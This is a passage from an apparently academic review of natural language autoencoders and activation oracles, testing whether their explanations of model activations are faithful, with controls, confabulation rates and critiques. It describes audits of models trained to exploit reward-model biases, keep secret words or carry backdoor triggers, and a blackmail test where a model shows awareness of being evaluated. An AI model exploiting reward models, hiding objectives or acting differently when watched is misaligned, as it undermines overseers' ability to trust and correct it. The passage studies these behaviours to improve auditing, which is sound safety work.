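| Gemma-4-E4B-it | Can be negative | Positive |

The modules trained on activations came closer to the target activations. A module trained to match predictions should match them better, and the comparison isn't quite even, because that module could edit every token while the other worked only on the question and the response. It is harder to explain the Gemma result this way, because Gemma's activations moved closer to the target while its predictions could end up further away than with no edit.

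This can happen because squared error weights every direction equally, whereas the later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. A module can lower its total error by correcting large differences that the later layers barely respond to, while introducing a small error in a direction that they amplify. An NLA's reconstructor minimises the same kind of error, so it could do the same. Without a test on the model's output, an increase in FVE from 0.70 to 0.75 is therefore not evidence that the text accounts for more of the behaviour.

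### Other layers and other tokens

Even a perfect account of one activation would cover only one layer at one token. Šekrst and Geld object that a single-layer NLA misses the information at every other layer, and a test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how much this can matter.

One experiment used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. An NLA that read a layer just before the middle of the network produced explanations that mentioned reward models, and some even named the fictional study from which the model had learned about the biases. NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but never produced the reward-model terms that connected them.

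Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also placed their general-purpose Claude NLAs two-thirds of the way through the model. They chose the earlier layer for this audit because previous work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor without that knowledge could easily have used the later layer and concluded that the model had a collection of odd habits. The FVE would not have revealed the problem, because it measures recovery of the layer that the NLA reads.

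Bazzani and Mossing saw a similar effect in models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. For six of the words, including "snow" and "moon", their NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, even though they had trained it only on layer 24. When they injected a concept at layer 12, the NLA also named it more often from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24. That result is partly due to taking the readings close to the injection, so the secret words are better evidence that information can be easier to read at one depth than at another. Giving the verbalizer several layers at once helped in both cases.

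The result also depends on which tokens are explained. The secret word appeared in explanations far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. In the blackmail test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations of 50 random tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and their NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than the model openly wrote about it. Even explanations of tokens right next to the written remark didn't mention it. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens to write, so they consider explaining every token impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

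An auditor also can't rely on choosing the tokens that look important. In the experiment on moral conflicts, much of the influence of the user's suggestion passed through the wording of the question and through spaces, line breaks and punctuation, whose explanations few people would think to read. When Im and colleagues replaced the original model's activations at those tokens with activations from the other version of the prompt, they recovered 16.2% of the change in Gemma's predictions and 19.3% in DeepSeek's. Doing the same at an equal number of random tokens recovered much less.

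### Information that may not go into words

Some of what an activation contains might be missing from every explanation because the verbalizer can't put it into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this as a speculative concern. They give the example of a model with a backdoor, trained to behave differently when a secret trigger appears. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when methods that work directly on its activations can detect it. They add that this doesn't seem to have been an obstacle in their audits so far. That is only mildly reassuring, because unless researchers planted the answer themselves, they couldn't distinguish an audit that missed something inexpressible from one with nothing to find.

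A verbalizer could express any vector in text by writing out its numbers, but it may not be able to do so in words that mean something to a reader. Exact quantities are probably hard to convey in such words, as EleutherAI's weak correlations for the strength of active directions suggest. A description like "references to legal contracts" gives little idea of whether the direction should have a strength of 2 or 7.

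This alone can't account for the 20% to 40% of the variance that the Claude NLAs leave unexplained. Longer training would probably close some of the gap, and the limit on the text's length must cause some of it too. An auditor can still test whether the text has lost a particular property. If a probe can read the property from the original activations, the auditor can train another probe on the reconstructions. If the second probe fails, the property wasn't preserved in a form that a probe can read. The failure wouldn't show whether the verbalizer was unable to express the property or used its words for something else.

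## Ruling out the input text and the explainer's own knowledge

A verbalizer that names the right country for Alice may have recovered only her name from the activation and answered from that. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion. Activation Oracles are especially prone to it because they are trained on nearby tokens. A separate problem is that a verbalizer can answer correctly from its own knowledge, even without an activation.

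### The same questions without the activation

Li and colleagues tested both possibilities, starting with six kinds of fact that earlier work had used to evaluate verbalizers: a country's currency, a dish's country of origin, an athlete's sport and position, the company behind a product, and the constellation a star belongs to. The target model read a text that mentioned the subject, and a verbalizer built from the same model answered a question about the subject. One verbalizer was trained with LatentQA and received all the activations from one layer. The other, Patchscopes, used a copy of the model without this training and received a single activation. The baseline was the same model, given the text and the question but no activations.

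| Model | LatentQA-trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The scores are the share of correct answers, averaged over the six categories. Text alone matched the trained verbalizer on Llama and beat it on Ministral. Patchscopes scored lowest, even though Li and colleagues inserted the activation at every layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted a question as correct if any of the outputs contained the answer.

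The trained Llama verbalizer did beat the baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and positions (0.66 against 0.59). The activations may have provided extra information, but the verbalizer may also have scored higher because its answers were shorter. Only the first 20 tokens of an answer counted, which penalises a wordy model, and LatentQA training teaches short answers.

A tie means that the test can't distinguish a verbalizer that reads the target model's knowledge from one that only recovers the text. Questions like these can show that an activation has lost the subject of the text, but not that the target model has added anything to the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept a similar limit on the five tests they used to track their NLAs during training. They expect a language model given the full input to score highly on all five, so they use the tests only to compare NLAs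 with one another.

### Rebuilding the text from activations

Text inversion can explain these scores only if the activations contain enough of the text. To check this, Li and colleagues trained separate models on 8.8 million passages to reproduce a text from its layer-15 activations. They then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama model that had no access to the activations.

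Text rebuilt from all of the layer's activations led to an average score of 0.64, the same as with the real text. Text rebuilt from a single activation was much less accurate, and the best average was 0.31. Patchscopes had scored 0.38, but over 15 layers and with many attempts per question. When restricted to layer 15 and one insertion point, it scored about 0.10. So the verbalizers could have answered by text inversion, though the experiment doesn't establish that they did.

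Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see an advantage in NLAs reading one activation at a time. A model asked afterwards whether it suspected a test could reread the whole conversation and notice things it had missed. They speculate that a verbalizer with a single activation is "structurally less able" to make such extra inferences, though they concede it could still make some.

The inversion experiment partly supports this argument. A single activation contains much less recoverable text than a whole layer, but was still enough to answer almost a third of the questions. A verbalizer that recovers "United States" doesn't need the rest of the sentence to name the currency. Giving a verbalizer more activations makes copying easier. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on 12 consecutive positions, and its explanations quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for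 their ordinary NLA.

Reconstruction scores also can't rule out the input text as the source of a description. The blog post *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* cites an earlier LessWrong post in which a language model wrote a description from the text alone, without seeing the activation. That description reportedly allowed about as good a reconstruction as the real verbalizer's.

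*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* allows a rough comparison between text-only descriptions and a complete NLA, through experiments on Qwen2.5-7B with altered warm starts. With Claude's ordinary summaries of the text, the reconstructor came within 0.09 of the complete NLA's FVE. This is unsurprising, since the target model computes the activation from the text. The gap doesn't measure what the verbalizer learned from the activation, because reinforcement learning also adapts the wording to the reconstructor.

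### Evidence that oracles follow nearby words

Some experiments test whether explainers use the text when they could use something else. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a blog post on the released oracles for Qwen3 models, describes a test with two versions of maths problems, one complete and one missing necessary information. The researchers collected 54 fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred naturally in the model's answers to both versions. The oracle had to judge from the activations whether information was missing.

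The words were identical but the model's situation was different, so an oracle that read the model's state should have given different answers. It gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing information, and when the problem was complete, it reported that something was missing 59% of the time. The test shows that the oracle's judgements about missing information weren't based on a signal in the activations. It doesn't prove that the oracle overlooked such a signal, because the activations at those fragments may not have recorded that anything was missing.

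Another test looked at points where the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of the oracle's explanations of why the model did so were both correct and specific. When the researchers discarded the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained. In some cases, they also edited the earlier reasoning without changing the words at the point where the oracle read the activations. In one, the model had been checking 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the edit made it check the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed to match, but "units digit" appeared in the text just before the activations it read. Every correct update in the experiment repeated a nearby keyword.

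### Facts that only one model knows

To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The target model learned these facts from biographies and interviews, and the verbalizer then had to report them from the target model's activations.

In one version of the dataset, the facts fitted the names. For example, someone with a typically Japanese name came from Japan. The LatentQA-trained verbalizer gave the right country 72% of the time. In another version, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and the verbalizer's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. When it read activations from a target model trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts more often than the ones the target model had learned, so it was apparently guessing from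 the names.

A third version used made-up names and made-up facts. Both the trained verbalizer and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes, even though the target model had learned the facts. Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer on made-up people as well, using a new set of 200 with at most ten possible values for each attribute. Finally, they gave this verbalizer activations from a target model that had never learned about these people. The table shows averages over the six attributes.

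| Who had learned the made-up facts | LatentQA-trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target model only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both models | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Accuracy rose from zero after the researchers trained both models, but it was just as high when the target model didn't know the facts. The rise therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer can read unfamiliar facts once it has the vocabulary for them. The verbalizer could recover a name and then answer from its own training, or guess from a short list of familiar values.

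Guessing probably accounts for a good part of the non-zero scores. With ten equally common values, a random guess is right a tenth of the time, and Patchscopes gets many guesses. It is also somewhat unclear how much the zeros prove, because the activations may have contained little accessible information about these facts. A linear probe trained on the target model's activations averaged only 0.25 on people outside its training data.

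Karvonen and colleagues report a more positive result for Activation Oracles, which recovered biographical facts that a target model had learned in fine-tuning and that weren't in the input. The oracles did this without having been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. The oracles' broader training may explain the difference, since Li and colleagues tested training on LatentQA alone. The zeros are therefore better read as a failure of two particular methods than as a limit on all verbalizers.

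### When the verbalizer is a copy of the model under audit

Most verbalizers start as copies of their target model, so the two usually share knowledge. This can confuse an audit, as it did with the Qwen3 oracles. Qwen3 encodes facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but when asked about them, it outputs denials or refusals. Researchers tested whether an oracle could extract these facts. Its answers did indicate that the model was hiding information, but on some prompts they revealed more when the researchers gave it no activations. Training the oracle to answer questions had apparently weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen3. On most prompts, an ordinary copy of Qwen given only the transcript did about as well as the oracle.

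The same problem affects Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit of the Claude 3.5 Haiku variant, in which some NLA explanations named the fictional study of reward-model biases. The NLA's training data contained no documents about the study, but the researchers initialised the NLA from the variant, and they acknowledge that its starting weights contained implicit knowledge of those documents. When the explanation of an activation from an omelette recipe mentions the study, the activation may have encoded the study, or it may have encoded only "chocolate" and the verbalizer added the study from knowledge in its own weights.

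Either would be a success for that audit. The verbalizer's memory came from the model under investigation, so the mention shows that the model had learned about the study. The mention is much weaker evidence that the model was using the study while writing the recipe. One test would be to run the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku answering the same prompts. If the explanations still named the study, they would be coming from the verbalizer's memory.

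Sharing the target model's training can also make a verbalizer miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles trained further on activations from models with a secret word. These oracles developed a blind spot for that word rather than becoming better at finding it. According to the paper's blog version, a standard oracle could still recover the concept, and a linear probe could still find it inside the failing oracle. The failing oracle went wrong when turning the concept into an output word, and it usually gave its wrong answers with confidence.

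### A secret word that is not in the text

Models trained to keep a word secret also provide the clearest evidence that explanations can go beyond the text. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied the released NLAs for four open models, unchanged, to twelve fine-tuned copies of those models. Each copy had learned to hint at one word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The explanations named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

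That figure includes the models' replies, where the verbalizer might have guessed the word from a hint. The stronger evidence comes from four prompts that ask for the secret and contain none of the three words. The three copies of each base model read exactly the same prompts. Explanations named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of the positions in these prompts and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The verbalizer was also the same, so only the activations differed, and neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain the result.

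This is probably an easy case, though, because fine-tuning had made one common noun important throughout the conversation. Even so, most explanations didn't mention it. The blog post on Qwen3 oracles reports a comparable success with steering. The researchers added a weak "pirate" vector to the model's activations, and the oracle detected the change while the output still looked normal to a language model reading it. Here too, the researchers had put a single strong concept directly into the activations.

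Recovering a secret word may not require a trained explainer. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, gave a GPT-4o-mini agent a searchable collection of 26 million activations from ordinary documents, each stored with its surrounding text. The agent couldn't see the text that produced the activation it had to explain. It looked up similar activations, worked out what their texts had in common, subtracted that theme from the activation and searched again. On Gemma 2 9B, the agent did better than an Activation Oracle and an SAE at finding the concepts in a passage and at eliciting secrets.

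Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that trained explainers don't yet extract insights beyond what is in their training data. This seems fair for the tasks they chose. The answers to those tasks are topics and words that are common in ordinary documents, so a trained explainer has little chance to show more. The result is still compatible with the secret being in the activation, since the search could hardly have found it if it weren't there.

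### What a model's activations reveal but its answers do not

Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that a model has but can't report when asked. They chose three properties that would help a model predict text: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. Qwen3-8B then had to identify each property under 32 different wordings of the question, once from the document and once from NLA explanations of its own activations at a few random positions. For almost every wording, it was more accurate with the explanations than with the document.

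This rules out a simple form of text inversion, in which the explanations just pass the text on to Qwen3-8B, because Qwen3-8B did worse when it was given the whole text. The verbalizer might still have recovered fragments of the text and been better than Qwen3-8B at drawing conclusions from them. Its warm start used descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, which could have taught it to recognise and name such things as eighteenth-century prose. Qwen3-8B also had 32 to 64 explanations to draw on, eight for each of four to eight positions. A closer baseline would be a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the same Sonnet descriptions and sampled just as often, but given the text instead of activations.

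Claude Opus 4.8 identified writers' native languages much better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did from the explanations, so giving the text to Opus is the better choice for someone who only wants to know a writer's native language. But Opus's answer wouldn't show whether Qwen3-8B represents the writer's native language, and the explanations are some evidence that it does.

Reasoning that the model doesn't write out would be a harder test, since the intermediate steps needn't appear anywhere in the text. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* describes such a test, in which the target models had to solve about 900 competition maths problems without writing out their working. Its researchers say that open NLAs "possibly, but definitely not reliably" reveal the hidden steps. A plausible step in an explanation would also need a text-only check, because a verbalizer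 that recovered the problem from the activations could work out a method itself.

### Controls for a new test

A text-only control gives the input and the question to a model that doesn't receive the activation. Two models are worth testing this way. A copy of the verbalizer's base model, given similar training and the same number of attempts, helps show whether the activation contributed anything. The strongest available model shows whether an auditor could have learned the fact without the explainer. If a text-only model matches the explainer, the test can't identify the source of the explainer's answers, and a different task is needed.

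A mismatched-activation control keeps the verbalizer and the question the same but changes the activation. There are several versions, and they rule out different things:

- **No activation.** Any correct answers that remain come from the question or the verbalizer's own knowledge, as with the Qwen3 oracle.
- **An activation from another text.** If the answer stays the same, it wasn't specific to this input. *Exploring generalization in NLAs* uses a related check, comparing reconstructions from the right descriptions with reconstructions from shuffled ones. A verbalizer that merely copied the input would pass both.
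- **An activation from the same text in a different state.** The state can differ because of fine-tuning, as with the secret words, or because of something earlier in the conversation, as with the missing information. If the explanation changes in the right way, the words at that position can't be responsible. When the earlier text differs, it still has to be checked for keywords the verbalizer might have picked up.

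A different-knowledge control uses facts that only one of the two models has learned. If only the target model has learned them, correct answers must come from its activations or from lucky guesses. The verbalizer should do no better than chance on facts that only it has learned. Both versions need an estimate of the guessing rate, which can be high when there are few possible answers. Li and colleagues also suggest a version that requires no invented people. It uses inputs to which the two models give different answers, and tests whether the verbalizer's answer moves towards the target model's when it receives the activation.

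When only the target model knows a fact, a failure is harder to interpret, because the activation may not contain the fact or the verbalizer may be unable to express it. A probe trained on the same activations can help distinguish these cases, as can a second verbalizer without the extra training that caused the blind spots for secret words.

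## Checking whether individual claims are true

An explanation can draw its content from the activation and still get most of its details wrong. Researchers therefore split explanations into single claims and check whether each is true of the text the target model was reading. They also alter each claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes, to see how much the reconstructor relies on it. A claim can pass one of these checks and fail the other.

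### Taking one explanation apart

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Run the target model on a text, take an activation, and have the verbalizer explain it.
2. Split the explanation into claims that can be true or false independently. A language model usually does this.
3. Have a judge model compare each claim with the text up to the activation. Lek and colleagues use three labels (supported, contradicted and unsupported), and the judge has to quote its evidence for the first two.
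4. Delete the claim, or replace it with an incompatible one, and give the edited explanation to the reconstructor.

One of Lek and colleagues' examples starts from the text "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". An NLA for Qwen misquoted the final clause as "his actual full name is Kristopher Ellis", then gave the name as Scott Gellell and as Tracy Ellzell. Its output also included the claim that a full stop or a continuation had to follow. The judge labelled the invented names as contradicted. The split below and the other labels are illustrative.

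| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| The text ends by giving someone's real name | Supported |
| The name is Kristopher Ellis | Contradicted |
| The last name is Scott Gellell | Contradicted |
| The full name is Tracy Ellzell | Contradicted |
| A full stop or a continuation comes next | About what follows, not about the text |

Three of the four claims about the text are false, so the error rate is 75%. A judge that merged the three names into one claim would report 50% for the same passage. The error rate also counts the one true claim the same as the others, although it is the most useful one in the passage.

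Step four could give a different result. "Gellell" and "Ellzell" both resemble the end of "Grizzell", the last word of the source. Changing "Ellzell" to "Brown" could well worsen the reconstruction, because the false name preserves part of the true one. The claim would then be grounded, meaning that altering it measurably worsens the reconstruction, even though it is false. Deleting the true claim might worsen the reconstruction only a little, since three invented names also convey that the text is about someone's name.

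### How often the claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the checkable claims, judged them and sorted them by how specific they were. For a text about Korean history, one claim about the theme was that the text concerned records of the Joseon dynasty, and one claim about an entity was that it mentioned a figure named Jungjong. The most specific claims were details such as alleged quotations.

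*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* reports that 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for entities and 24% for details. A named person is therefore only slightly more likely to be correct than an exact quotation. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, one explanation of a text about Korean historical records named the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real set of Korean court annals that the text didn't mention.

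The open models do worse. Lek and colleagues tested four NLAs released by Anthropic and three they trained using the same basic method.

| NLA | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the text taken up by those claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, released | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B, released | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B, released | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, released | 76.4% | 56.9% |
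| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 83.7% | 68.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B, retrained | 77.8% | 44.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, retrained | 81.3% | 41.5% |

Larger target models seem to help up to a point, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama does no better than a Gemma model less than half its size. The retrained NLAs for Qwen and Gemma differ from the released ones by nine and five percentage points, even though they explain the same models. Gaps of that size between two target models could therefore come from how the NLAs were trained.

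The measured accuracy also depends on the judge and the counting rule. Lek and colleagues count a claim as a failure if the source doesn't settle it. The partial-credit judge in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* skips such claims. Bazzani and Mossing have Claude Opus 4.8 sort claims into ones about the text, ones about what will follow and ones nobody can check, and they compute accuracy only for claims about the text. If an explanation calls an undated document "a 2024 blog post", the date counts against it under the first rule but may not count under the other two.

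An explanation can also have a low error rate because it is vague. "The text announces an event" is less likely to be false than a claim that names the university. When Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA against false claims from the start, its explanations became more accurate mainly by becoming vaguer.

An explanation with a high error rate can still be useful. Lek and colleagues gave a judge model only the explanation and ten possible continuations of the source, each 32 tokens long. With the four released NLAs, the judge picked the real continuation 96.6% to 99.0% of the time. The theme and the last few words are probably enough for this, and the verbalizer tends to get those right.

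Drawing several explanations and keeping the best one reduces the share of false claims only slightly. In an experiment in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, 74.7% of the claims in a randomly drawn explanation were false. When a judge that could check the truth chose the best of five explanations, the figure fell to 68.8%. So most of the errors aren't due to chance in sampling.

A more likely cause is that the activation doesn't hold the details in a form the verbalizer can read. The same paper took 316 false claims whose correct value was a single token and looked for that token in the target model. At the layer the NLA reads, the logit lens ranked it among the top 50 tokens only 0.6% of the time. The figure rose to 10.1% near the end of the network, while a trained probe stayed at roughly 5% throughout. The logit lens is a weak test in the middle of a network because it measures how ready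 the model is to output a word, but the probe result supports the same conclusion. The warm start taught the verbalizer to write specific, fluent paragraphs, and it still does so when it has few specifics to draw on.

### Flat in one set of models, rising in another

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought training might reduce false claims, because true claims help the reconstruction more. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude NLAs and rose in all three of Lek and colleagues' retrained models.

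Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 between FVE and an index of confabulation. These overstate the relationship, because half of the index measures defects in the writing, and any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated. But their separate plot of unsupported and contradicted claims shows that the share of these claims also rose, so there is still a conflict to explain.

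The counting rule could explain part of the difference. If training leads a verbalizer to add more assertions that the source doesn't settle, Lek and colleagues' rate goes up, whereas Haiku extracted only claims it classed as checkable, which would leave those assertions out. But this can't be the full explanation, because the judge in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* also skipped undecidable claims and still recorded a drop of nearly two thirds in plausible claims on Qwen. Errors by the judge could also hide some of a change, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that Haiku sometimes miscategorises claims, but it would have to do so very often to hide a drop that large.

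Claude Opus 4.6 is far larger than the models in the other experiments, and its NLA was trained on a different mix of text. A real difference between large and small models seems the most likely explanation, but confirming it would require testing both with the same judge and texts. Outside researchers can't run that comparison because Anthropic has released NLAs for open models only. For any given NLA, it is safer to measure the rate directly than to assume either trend.

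### Deleting a claim

If the reconstructor relied only on true claims, an auditor could test a claim by deleting it, and distrust it if the reconstruction didn't change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with claims about the input. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated false claim.

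Both trends held on average but were noisy in individual transcripts, so the researchers describe the reconstructor as only a weak check on single claims. Deleting a claim can also remove several details at once. For example, deleting the claim that a text mentions a Korean figure named Jungjong removes both the word "Korean" and the name, so a worse reconstruction wouldn't show which of the two mattered.

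### Reversing a claim

Swapping Jungjong for another Korean king would isolate the name. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* uses edits of this kind, called flips, on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The grounding of a claim c in an explanation z is the drop in the reconstruction score when c alone changes:

grounding(c) = score(z) − score(z with c flipped)

The score is the rescaled cosine similarity used in the paraphrase tests, and the original explanations average 0.84. A claim counts as grounded if flipping it lowers the score by more than a threshold. Of 1,517 specific claims that a language model picked out as salient, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. Flips that shouldn't matter rarely changed the score by as much as 0.02, so the result isn't mainly noise.

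The paper presents its main figure of about 2% as a lower bound. This is reasonable because, in a control with a topic that the activation was known to encode, the reconstruction score recovered the topic only 28% of the time. If flips missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5% (2.1 / 0.28). This correction is rough, since specific facts may be harder to detect than topics.

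A flip can also miss something when an explanation conveys the same fact in several places, as the three invented names did for Jonn Hart, because changing one leaves the others. Masking all the content words at once made the score collapse, so the words matter a great deal together even though a single change seldom affects the score.

Careless editing biases the estimate upward instead. One model tested as an editor made valid flips only 68.4% of the time. It also often rewrote surrounding words, which inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold. The published figures come from an editor that was right 99.3% of the time, with a filter for the remaining errors.

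The 2% covers both true and false claims, and it would be a bad sign if the false ones were grounded, so a low figure is not a fault in itself. However, when a claim has no measurable effect on the score, training does almost nothing to make the verbalizer get it right.

### Finding the right activation versus finding the true description

Denamganaï tests for the same weakness by comparing candidate descriptions. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector, and the test selects the one whose vector is closest to the real activation. This favours the NLA because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer, and because the test uses the real activation, which a person reading an explanation doesn't have.

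The first test used 40 conversations. It compared the NLA's explanation of each one with eight explanations of other conversations, and the conversation's own explanation won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï calls this identification.

The second test, discrimination, used rivals that differed from the original explanation in a single claim. For example, one original made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and its rival changed "trademark" to "copyright". A judge model confirmed a change of meaning in only 48% of attempted rivals, and many were harmless rewordings, such as "advantages" for "benefits". In the 35 conversations that remained, the original won 60.2% of the time. The standard error is 6.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. Changing two or four claims instead of one made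 little difference. There may still be a faint signal, since explanations with a word swapped mechanically, without any attempt to falsify a claim, all scored at chance.

The geometry explains why one claim matters so little. The reconstruction from the original explanation already misses the activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost exactly at right angles to the existing error. For small angles, such errors combine roughly as the sides of a right-angled triangle:

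√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06

The error therefore grows by only about 0.06 degrees, which matches the average Denamganaï measured for one-claim rivals. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, so rewording a true account affected reconstruction far more than making one of its claims false.

A serious weakness of the experiment is that Denamganaï assumes the NLA's own explanation is true and the rivals are false by comparison. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of claims from the same NLA, the one released for Qwen, were unsupported or contradicted. Many rivals may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, in which case the two explanations would not differ in truth.

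Suppose, as an extreme case, that only a fifth of the claims were true before they were altered, and that the original won every time it was true and half the time otherwise. The original would then win 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60% of the time, almost exactly the observed 60.2%. The reconstructor is unlikely to distinguish true claims from false ones perfectly when the edits move the vector so little, but this result can't rule it out. Repeating the test with only the original claims that the conversation supports would be much more informative.

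Lek and colleagues have evidence that explanations do carry some fine distinctions. They compare a source with a closely related one that has a different answer to some question. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", for example, differ on who lent the book. A judge model answers from the explanation of the right source and then from the explanation of its near-twin, and the score is

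log [p(correct answer | right explanation) / p(correct answer | near-twin's explanation)]

An explanation that only mentions a loan scores zero. Over the first few hundred training steps, the average score rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4. At the final values, the right explanation made the correct answer roughly 3 to 11 times as probable.

This doesn't contradict Denamganaï's result, because the judge here reads the explanation as English, while Denamganaï's test depends on a small shift in a vector. The average covers 12 tasks, including broad ones such as topic, sentiment and language, so it doesn't show that an explanation can be trusted on names or quotations. But it shows that explanations can become more informative about a particular text while the share of false claims in them grows.

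### The argument that reconstruction cannot test a description

Šekrst and Geld expect results like these because the score measures whether a text is enough to recover the activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly.

They illustrate this with an invented explanation in two parts. The first part identifies the state by listing words that activate it, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". A reconstructor could find roughly the right vector from the mention of apologetic words. The second part characterises the state by saying that its role is to soften bad news. If the second part adds nothing to the reconstruction, deleting it won't make the reconstruction worse. Neither will replacing it with a false role, such as estimating the reader's social class, provided the new words don't move the vector. If the second part does move the vector, the verbalizer gets credit for the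 movement whether or not the stated role is right.

This is hard to dispute logically, but its practical importance depends on how often false wording reconstructs activations well. An experiment in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* suggests that such wording is easy to find. The experiment used a version of Pythia-160M trained to keep certain words readable in its activations. Replacing a true word in an explanation with a random false one lowered the score by 0.173. Using the false word that lowered the score least reduced the drop to 0.022, which is 87% smaller.

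Šekrst and Geld are less convincing about the deletion test. They argue that if the score measured truth, false claims would carry the same penalty whether or not they were close to the text. Since deleting a related false claim hurts the score more than deleting an unrelated one, they conclude that the score measures proximity. But a false claim can be partly true. The mention of the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" correctly conveys Korea, the right dynasty and historical records. The result therefore fits their view, but a score that measured degrees of truth would produce the same ordering.

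Their stronger point about the test is that if the advantage of true claims were large enough to guide training, false claims would become rarer over time. Instead, the rate of false claims stayed flat in the Claude NLAs and rose in the open ones.

### Reading for themes, repetition and agreement with SAEs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat a good reconstruction as proof that an explanation is true, and they suggest several ways to read explanations more safely. The simplest is to read for themes and ignore the specifics. Themes were supported more than twice as often as entities or details, but more than a third of the themes in the Opus 4.6 explanations were still unsupported.

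Šekrst and Geld object that the advice to read an explanation for its theme works least well where people most need it. The auditor is supposed to treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it by other means, which is feasible for ordinary behaviour. But when a production model might be hiding an objective, there may be no known answer to test against, so the auditor has only the theme to rely on.

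A second safeguard is to check whether claims recur across tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often the claims made at the final token also appeared at earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. This check can be done without knowing which claims are true, and it should filter out details that the verbalizer makes up anew each time.

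Checking whether a claim recurs can't filter out a consistent mistake. A verbalizer that had learned to write "market" for "forest" would do so at every token about a forest. The ten explanations also aren't independent evidence, since one verbalizer wrote them all from activations with nearly the same context. Themes probably recur more often than details, so recurring claims may have some of their advantage because they are less specific, not because they are repeated. Comparing recurring and non-recurring claims at the same level of specificity would separate the two effects.

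Agreement with an SAE is a more independent check, because the SAE takes the activation as input and isn't trained on the verbalizer's text. It also gives evidence that a concept is in the activation and not just in the source text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between explanations and active SAE features, but had difficulty measuring it precisely because the explanations were often more specific than the features. For example, a feature for Korean history supports the theme of an explanation but doesn't test whether the name Jungjong is correct, so SAEs help most with thematic claims, which were already the most reliable.

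### Claims about what the model believes or plans

None of these checks can show whether a claim about the model's beliefs or plans is true. Deleting "the model is deciding to soften bad news" and measuring the reconstruction would only show whether those words affect the vector. If the claim recurs, or an SAE feature for apologies is active, that is evidence that something related to apologies is present, not that the model is making such a decision. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit their findings on confabulation to claims about the input, and Denamganaï's rival claims were also about the conversation.

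Šekrst and Geld propose putting identifying and characterising claims in separate fields of NLA reports, and marking the characterising ones as hypotheses until someone has tested them on the model. This would help readers, though some phrases could go in either field. For example, one explanation of a blackmail transcript contained the words "this is a safety evaluation context". These words could describe the kind of text, which anyone can check, or what the model believes.

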